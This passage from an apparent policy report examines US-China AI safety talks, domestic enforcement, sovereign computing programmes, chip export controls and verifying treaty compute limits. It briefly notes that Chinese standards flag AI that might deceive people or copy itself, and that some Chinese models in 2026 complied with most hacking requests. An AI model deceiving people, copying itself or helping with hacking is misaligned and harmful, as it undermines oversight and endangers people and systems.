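The 1971 rule on response would work well for hosted models, since a developer can switch them off. It would not work for an open-weight model that a third party had downloaded, because neither the developer nor its government could shut down that copy. A warning about such a model could at most include advice on how to defend against it.

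### How much to put on the agenda

MacCarthy and Schonander want the dialogue to stay modest. Technical officials would meet regularly and compare how they test models and reduce risks, starting with cyberattacks, help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and failures that could badly damage critical infrastructure. Nobody would trade concessions. Export controls, Chinese access to American models and China's policy of publishing weights would be left out. The two governments might later agree on red lines, but only once regular contact had restored a minimum of trust.

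They take the term "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues for discussion and action in which each country does what it thinks wise for its own reasons and keeps the other informed, as with the nuclear statement in Lima. Paul Triolo, the industry analyst who wants a red line against stealing models, would go further and build a crisis management system. His red lines would also cover AI-enabled cyber operations, biological risks, military escalation by autonomous systems, and use of AI by groups outside government control.

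Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hopes for safety agreements that place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on American capabilities. He also wants tighter export controls to keep the American lead as large as possible, and thinks the United States can pursue both as long as the safety talks do not cover the controls.

The main disagreement is about whether a promise by one side is useful without a matching promise from the other. For some risks it clearly is. An American company that tests its model for help with biological weapons makes Americans safer even if no Chinese company does the same, so Sheehan's parallel action is enough. But a country that slows down alone gives up its lead and may get no safety in return, so slowing down would require a bargain of the kind McGuire describes and a way to check it.

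McGuire is probably right that export controls do not rule out talks, since the new chip rules did not stop the Shenzhen meeting. Limits on China's AI development would be harder to agree on. If a government openly trying to stay ahead proposed one, Beijing would have good reason to see it as one more export control. For this reason, MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the talks to seek such limits.

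Triolo's position has held up better than MacCarthy and Schonander expected. They wrote in July that a crisis mechanism with red lines was more than anyone could reasonably hope for in the next round, but by late September the governments had agreed on a channel. The channel has no public red lines, though, and MacCarthy and Schonander had themselves suggested that each side might promise to contact the other in an emergency. Sun thinks a channel can come before trust, because it only requires both sides to admit they are vulnerable to the same things.

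Leaving open-weight models off the agenda works against the purpose of the talks, which Bessent described in May as keeping strong models away from non-state actors, because anybody can download China's strongest models. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the two sides discuss how to make open models safer, without pressing China to stop publishing them. That avoids a quarrel that would probably end the talks, but safeguards that users can remove do not keep a model from a criminal group. Moonshot's decision to remove hacking material from its training data is the more promising precedent, though the effect was modest. It was also parallel action, since the company did it without a treaty.

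The choice of first subject matters too. Asia Society suggests starting with chemical, biological and nuclear misuse, because neither government wants such abilities to reach third parties. Both also have relevant work to contribute. American nuclear laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a classified setting since April 2024, and China's official AI safety framework lists misuse in all three fields. Hacking is a much more delicate subject, since each government accuses the other of it. Unfortunately, nearly all the known incidents of 2026 were break-ins, so the channel's first real message would probably be about hacking.

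### Enforcement at home

National control of networks could plausibly help coordination. Companies train the models that a treaty would cover, so a government that cannot make its companies comply has little to offer in a negotiation. China can make its companies comply. A company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration before offering it to the Chinese public, and the Great Firewall can block unregistered foreign services.

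If a treaty required every powerful model to be tested before release for whether it would help someone make biological weapons, China could add the test to a procedure that companies already follow. It could also use its firewall to block a service based in a country that had refused to sign. The United States would have to create such a procedure, because its testing centre has only voluntary agreements with developers, and an executive order of June 2026 merely encourages them to give the government up to 30 days of access before release.

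The registration system shows that China can enforce AI rules, but so far Beijing has used that power mostly for purposes other than AI safety. Under the technical requirements that the standards committee published in 2024, developers must test a model on at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks. The first group of risks covers content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination and breach of copyright. Providers are also asked to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, or help to write malware or make biological weapons, but the document sets no test for any of these. The lack of tests may explain how Chinese developers could release models in 2026 that complied with most hacking requests.

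Most of this power comes from a government's legal authority over its own developers, not from the network. The US has no national firewall, yet in June 2026 its Commerce Department shut down two models within hours by writing a letter to one company. A firewall adds some control over foreign services, though the evidence from ChatGPT suggests that it would keep out companies better than individuals. It adds almost no control over model weights, and Chinese registration also doesn't cover weights that a developer publishes abroad.

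Relying on closed networks makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a government is enforcing anything. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same problem with arms treaties. By 1972 each country could count the other's missile silos by satellite, and that year's treaties barred both from interfering with the satellites or hiding what they were meant to observe. Satellite photographs of a data centre, however, cannot show what the computers inside are doing.

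Much of what foreigners know about Chinese AI instead comes over the open internet. They download the models, read the papers and follow official notices. If China closed those routes, other governments would have less reason to trust its promises, even if it enforced them strictly at home, because officials with the power to punish a violation can also conceal it. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports a related argument for the dialogue from Jeannette Chu, a former American export control officer in Beijing, who said at an event that talking was how the United States got "visibility into where China is going". She was partly interested in finding weaknesses to exploit, and a Chinese official who read her remarks might say less.

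American barriers cause the same difficulty in the other direction. Asia Society notes that Chinese researchers say they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, and that people in Washington can easily take this as a demand for American technology. Triolo calls Chinese access to such models "politically radioactive" in the United States.

Geoblocks and filters are mostly rules, so a treaty could let named inspectors through them, or bring the inspectors to the data centre so they don't need the network. But a government willing to agree to that has already overcome most of the distrust that led to the barriers. For the moment, national control helps most with agreements that neither side has much reason to break, such as keeping terrorists from getting help with biological weapons. It helps least with limits on the AI race, where a government would gain from cheating and its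 rival would have trouble finding out.

### Wider forums

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to assess the evidence on AI, and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance where governments can discuss it. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the panel's members. China supports a central role for the UN, where it can count on many votes from developing countries.

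China is also building its own forum. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. At a conference there a year later, it formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly in the developing world, according to Asia Times (2026). The United States prefers smaller groups of friendly countries. At a G7 meeting in 2026, participants suggested a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, and the State Department runs an initiative called Pax Silica to secure supply chains for AI data centres.

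These groups mostly mirror the division between the two countries. The American government objects to more than China's part in them. After the September agreement, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, adds that Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A UN body that both countries attended might carry some ideas between them, but the United States, one of its two most important members, would be there reluctantly.

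Informal groups do better at connecting rival countries, perhaps because they have no power to bind anyone. Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University have signed statements on red lines for AI alongside Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. Asia Society sees people like them as the most likely source of working-level expertise and trust for an official channel. It reports that American officials have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety researchers, even at international meetings that both attended, where internet restrictions did not separate them.

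## Does sovereign compute entrench rival AI development?

China's domestic chip industry is entrenching a rival track of AI development, but most other national computing programmes are not. The EU, India, Britain and the Gulf states mainly buy American chips, and American companies run or rent much of the capacity. These programmes could still help with safety, because a country needs far fewer chips to test a downloadable model than to train one. The split between American and Chinese chips matters most for agreements to cap the computing power developers use in training, because inspectors would have to check compliance through chips and data centres.

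### What it means to control computing

A government may claim control of a data centre because it stands on national territory, because a domestic company owns it, or because domestic suppliers make its chips. Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu treat these as separate levels of sovereignty in *AI Compute Sovereignty*. A government can send inspectors to a data centre on its territory and apply its own law there. A foreign owner, however, also answers to its home government, and whoever supplies the chips can withhold replacements and upgrades. Data localization laws secure at most the first level, since an American company can usually satisfy them by building a data centre in the country.

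Oxford Internet Institute researchers studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the global market. They found 132 cloud regions (clusters of linked data centres) with AI chips, in 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. The EU had 27 of these regions, the United States 26 and China 22. Nine of the 33 countries had only chips suited to running finished models, not training them. Brazil was the only host in South America and South Africa the only one in Africa.

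Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify as sovereign by ownership, although this count leaves out small local cloud companies. Most of the regions depend on chips from Nvidia, an American company.

A count of regions doesn't show how large they are. The same team learned in interviews for its earlier census, *Compute North vs. Compute South*, that cloud companies treat the number of chips in each region as highly confidential. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI computing capacity in 2025 and the EU less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The EU therefore has about as many regions as the United States but at most a fifteenth of its AI computing power.

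American companies also run much of the capacity in other countries. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18% of them, but these made up 48% of total investment. Among projects with reported AI uses, the American share of investment was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% by value, which the researchers consider an underestimate because China publishes little. They could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of the total, so the American share of all investment could be anywhere from 48% to 84%. The data end in 2024, before the largest recent projects.

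The June 2026 order against Anthropic showed why an operator's nationality matters, since an American cloud company would have to obey a similar order about its data centre in Frankfurt.

### What governments are building

The figures below mix different years and kinds of chip, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

| Programme | Public money | Chips | Main suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | Up to €10 billion, with about €1 billion of EU money firm | Up to about 250,000 in the first phase, at least 600,000 if completed | Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm have signed letters of intent |
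| India's AI Mission | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) | More than 38,000 | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Google |
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | Mostly through state-backed companies | American approval in November 2025 for up to 35,000 advanced chips for each country's leading AI company | Nvidia |
| United Kingdom | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | 5,448 in Isambard-AI, its main public AI supercomputer | Nvidia |
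| China | 344 billion yuan (about $48 billion) in a 2024 chip fund | No official total | Huawei and other domestic companies, and Nvidia under licence |

The European Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on 30 July 2026, with a headline budget of €30 billion, two thirds of which is supposed to come from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives targets of at least 75,000 advanced chips at each of four sites and 100,000 at each of three larger ones. These appear to be totals for the second of two phases. The EU funding per site listed in CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* adds up to €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second. The €4 billion depends on a budget that member states have not yet agreed.

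Governments promise to buy computing time once a site is running, rather than paying for construction, and the EU's share cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. Operators have to find other customers for the remaining capacity. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that these may include the big American cloud companies, and that the services they sell from the site may fall outside its sovereignty conditions. The EU would then control the territory and perhaps the ownership, but depend on the United States for the chips and part of the revenue. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now gives bidders for the smaller sites until February 2027, because some governments had not finished their budget procedures.

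OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, was running about 100,000 Nvidia chips by December 2025, as many as one of the EU's largest sites is supposed to have when finished. Phillips-Robins and colleagues also estimate that Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres have less computing power combined than the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The whole €30 billion is about a twentieth of the $670 billion that the biggest American technology companies are spending on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

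India has spread its AI funding widely, choosing 20 proposals for Indian models, eight of them for small models, and approving subsidized computing for 237 projects (*Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects*, 2026). Private companies own the chips, and the government subsidizes their use, bringing the rate to about ₹65 (under a dollar) an hour, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026). Sahdev would rather spend the money on Indian-language data, since chips lose their value within a few years. The companies that won bids to supply the chips are also likely to sell capacity to foreign firms, according to *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (Business Standard, 2026).

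The Gulf states have more money and build faster, but need Washington's permission. The Emirati company G42 owns Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate with Nvidia chips. Phillips-Robins and colleagues ranked the UAE first among ten countries for returns on a new data centre, mainly because projects there take about 22 months, compared with 42 in Germany. Their ranking left out the war with Iran, whose military has publicly threatened Stargate UAE. A prolonged war would drop the UAE to sixth.

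A House of Commons committee warned in 2026 that Britain "may not be able to count even on its allies" for access to technologies. The University of Oxford's *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI* (2026) describes similar concerns from researchers, who told parliament that Britain hosts significant AI infrastructure but does not control enough of it.

China is the only country in the table trying to replace American chips. Its state fund invests in chip factories and the companies that supply them. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend 910C chips in 2026, but the 910C is weaker than Nvidia's best chip, and manufacturing has been a bottleneck.

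### The controls on chips and models

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2026, the Commerce Department relaxed one limit and began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. The H200 is an older design, but much more powerful than the chips Nvidia had made to comply with earlier limits. The rule requires testing in the United States and caps sales to China at half the volume sold to American customers. Chinese officials at first held up imports, according to press reports, and then approved some purchases. The Chinese government wants its AI companies to have good chips and also to buy from Huawei.

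Chinese developers could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in data centres abroad. An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if the data centre that uses them supplies significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The requirement applies to the chip, so the Commerce Department does not have to argue, as it did in June, that using a service over the internet is itself an export.

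The rule could slow Moonshot. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the company expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses overseas computing entirely. The estimate comes from unnamed sources and describes the worst case. It implies that Moonshot now takes about six months between major releases. Because Moonshot falls further behind the frontier between releases, doubling the interval would add about three months to its average lag, assuming each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. Other Chinese developers could fill part of the gap, though those that rent chips abroad face the same rule.

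On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for building models, agents and computing clusters. A company would need permission to deploy a restricted model on servers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and that other open-source exports would get simpler licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

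The American and Chinese rules could both apply to one data centre. If a Chinese developer rented machines in Malaysia to serve customers in Southeast Asia, the operator might need an American licence for the chips, and the developer might need a Chinese licence for the model. Publishing the weights would be easier, because customers could then run the model on their own machines. The two sets of controls may therefore encourage Chinese companies to publish weights, the form of release that is hardest to recall.

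### The argument that rival tracks are hardening

Developers usually program Nvidia's chips through its CUDA platform, while Huawei has its own platform, CANN. A team that has spent years tuning its code for one loses time and money by switching, so early choices tend to last. DeepSeek said in August 2025 that it had designed a number format in one of its models for the next generation of Chinese chips. If more developers do the same, methods for examining a model's inner workings or recording what a training run did might need two versions.

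Separate supply also reduces each side's leverage. Washington can threaten to withhold chips only as long as Chinese companies want them, and each new restriction gives those companies another reason to invest in Huawei. A China that no longer bought American chips would also have less to lose from a breakdown in relations. But Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry years before the 2022 controls, so much of this separation would probably have happened anyway.

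Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025) describes moves by Washington and American technology companies as an attempt to make other countries choose between American and Chinese technology. CIGI's *Sovereignty by Download* describes American AI as a centralized system in which developers keep the model weights and control safety themselves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to pool their energy, capital and supply chains, and to share safety research and standards for reporting incidents. Such a coalition would probably improve coordination among its members, but if it developed its standards without China, the two sides would later have to reconcile their standards.

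More computing power could also mean more developers for an agreement to cover. A finished gigafactory with 100,000 advanced chips could train a very large model, and France's Mistral already develops large models. A treaty between the United States and China would be less useful if a developer in Paris, Abu Dhabi or Bengaluru could do what it prohibited.

### The argument that dependence continues

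Having chips does not make a country a frontier developer. India's 237 approved projects have received about 9.3 million hours of computing on single chips. Nvidia's H100, a common chip for training, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, the total is:

9.3 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10^14 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Together, the 237 projects have received roughly enough computing to train one model at that threshold, and many of them probably use weaker chips. The 20 Indian models may have separate allocations, so the whole programme could be larger. Even so, it looks much more like support for many small users than an attempt to catch up with OpenAI.

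This fits what governments seem to want. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* argues that they mostly want to be able to make their own choices in a market that the United States and China dominate, since few think full self-sufficiency is possible. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that countries behind the frontier may care more about adopting AI quickly than about owning every part of it, and quick adoption usually means using existing models.

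Suppliers have responded to this demand with products they sell to governments as sovereign AI. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* examined such products from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI, and found that they give customers more control over equipment and data but often rearrange their dependence on the suppliers instead of removing it. In Europe, a June 2026 Commission report listed the five leading cloud providers, all of them American, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026).

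Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries work out where they depend on others and diversify their suppliers. Singh and Sengupta give a mathematical version of this. In their model, a government divides a budget between data, computing, models and local norms, and separately chooses how open to be, from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully connected). Openness brings benefits that level off and risks that rise steadily. The best level is:

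O = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

Here α is the weight the government puts on sovereignty over openness, g and k describe the benefits of openness, p is the exposure it brings, and λ is how much the government minds that exposure. The budget does not appear, so in the model, spending more on its own computing gives a government no reason to close itself off. But this result depends on assuming that the two choices are independent, and the model leaves out how rivals react. It shows that a country can build its own capacity and stay open, not that countries will do so.

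The best safety argument for national computing is that testing a model takes much less computing than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 2.8 terabytes, so 35 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each could hold it, and a few more would provide working space. Thorough testing would need several copies running at once, but a few hundred chips would be plenty. Britain, India and most EU countries have that many, and a smaller state could rent them.

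A country with its own computing could check whether a Chinese open-weight model helps people write malware in the country's language, or whether a fix to the model's safeguards works. More chips would not give it access to a hosted American model, though. Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* argues that smaller states should pool enough computing to make their rules credible, because whoever controls the computing can otherwise ignore those rules. Pooled computing would give these states somewhere to run models if a foreign supplier withdrew, but it would help little in negotiating with Anthropic or OpenAI over a model whose weights they do not have.

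Countries other than China will probably remain dependent on American suppliers for the next few years. This is less certain in the longer term, because dependence can push governments to seek alternatives. European leaders already worry that foreign suppliers could use technology as a weapon against them, and the June order gave them an example. If Washington did the same with cloud services, governments that now buy American chips for convenience would have a strong reason to pay for alternatives.

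### What would separate the two arguments

Chip purchases are the easiest evidence to collect. If the gigafactories and Gulf clusters are still buying almost entirely from Nvidia and AMD in 2028, China will have the only rival hardware industry. If Gulf or Indian data centres start buying Huawei's chips in large numbers, the Chinese track will have spread beyond China.

A split would show up in software before hardware, because developers choose their software long before a country replaces its data centres. Researchers could check whether new Chinese models still run well on Nvidia's chips on the day of release, and whether common testing tools work on Huawei's. So far the two countries' AI research remains closely connected, since researchers in each still use the other's open-weight models.

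Another useful measure is how the programmes divide their computing time among training new models, adapting existing ones and testing. Governments could publish these figures. If most of the time goes to adapting models from elsewhere, the number of developers a treaty would have to cover is growing slowly. If safety institutes get a regular share, sovereign compute is helping coordination directly.

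Safety practice matters more than which chips developers use, but is harder to measure. Developers can agree or disagree about testing for biological weapons whatever chips they use. Hardware explains little of the gap between China's requirements, which focus on content, and American developers' tests for hacking and biological misuse. Comparing the safety tests that developers on each side publish each year would show whether their practices are converging while their chips diverge.

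### Checking an agreement through chips and data centres

Most proposals for an AI treaty would set a threshold for training compute and require oversight above it. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain that compute is an attractive basis for such limits because it is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, so it can be detected, measured and withheld. They propose a treaty under which an international network of AI safety institutes would audit models above a compute threshold and could pause their development.

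The reviewed proposals set very different limits. Under the same assumptions as for India's projects, one chip completes 10^21 operations in about 29 days, so dividing each limit by 10^21 gives roughly the number of chips that could reach it within a month.

| Limit (operations) | Where it comes from | H100 chips needed to reach it in about a month |
|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | Treaty proposal by Miotti and Wasil | 1 |
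| 10^23 | Treaty proposal by Bilge | 100 |
| 10^24 | Proposal by Trager and others | 1,000 |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act; proposal by PauseAI | 10,000 |
| 10^26 | President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked | 100,000 |

At the lowest limit on training compute, inspectors would have to watch every office with a good graphics chip, which is not feasible. At 10^26 operations, they would be looking for data centres the size of the one in Abilene, Texas, which uses more than 200 megawatts and is hard to hide. Sovereign compute matters most between these limits. Britain's Isambard-AI, with its 5,448 chips, could pass 10^24 operations within a week, so a limit at that level would bring most national programmes under the treaty. A limit of 10^26 would leave nearly all of them out until the gigafactories open.

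Any limit on computing has to fall over time, because better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability. A lower limit covers more sites. Experts also disagree about whether to count the computing that developers use after the first stage of training. Distillation further weakens a limit, because a student model can gain abilities with far less computing than its teacher needed to develop them.

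If most countries keep using American chips and American cloud companies, it becomes easier for the United States to check other countries' AI computing, but not the reverse. Inspectors could use Nvidia's sales records to estimate how many chips each country has. Richardson and colleagues suggest that data centre operators could keep records, verify AI companies' claims about their computing use, and enforce rules. American companies run about half of foreign capacity by value, so Washington could use them to monitor much of the world.

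Other governments would have little reason to accept this as verification, because they would have no similar view of American data centres. China already distrusts American hardware. In July 2025 its Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over possible "back doors" in the H20 chip, after members of the US Congress proposed tracking the location of exported chips. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. A treaty that relied on monitoring devices inside Nvidia's chips would face the same suspicion.

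If the American and Chinese chip industries separated completely, inspectors would lose the industries' shared records. The United States could no longer use Nvidia's sales to estimate how many chips China has, and would have to rely on Chinese declarations, satellite images, electricity use and site visits. Inspectors would also need methods that work on Huawei's chips, and Huawei would be reluctant to reveal details about them. Satellites cannot show what the machines are doing, so inspectors would still need site visits or trusted monitoring equipment.

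One advantage of separate chip industries would be that each side could install jointly designed monitoring equipment on chips it trusted. American and Soviet negotiators reached arms control agreements without a common missile industry, but they could monitor each other's missiles by satellite. Neither side's chips have equivalent equipment for monitoring AI training yet.

The November rule on overseas data centres could help build part of this system. To comply, operators have to know whether their customers are Chinese companies and how much computing those customers use, and an inspector would want the same records. But operators are collecting them to enforce a restriction on one country. If they later offered to act as neutral record-keepers for a treaty, Chinese negotiators would have good reason to ask who else had access to the records.
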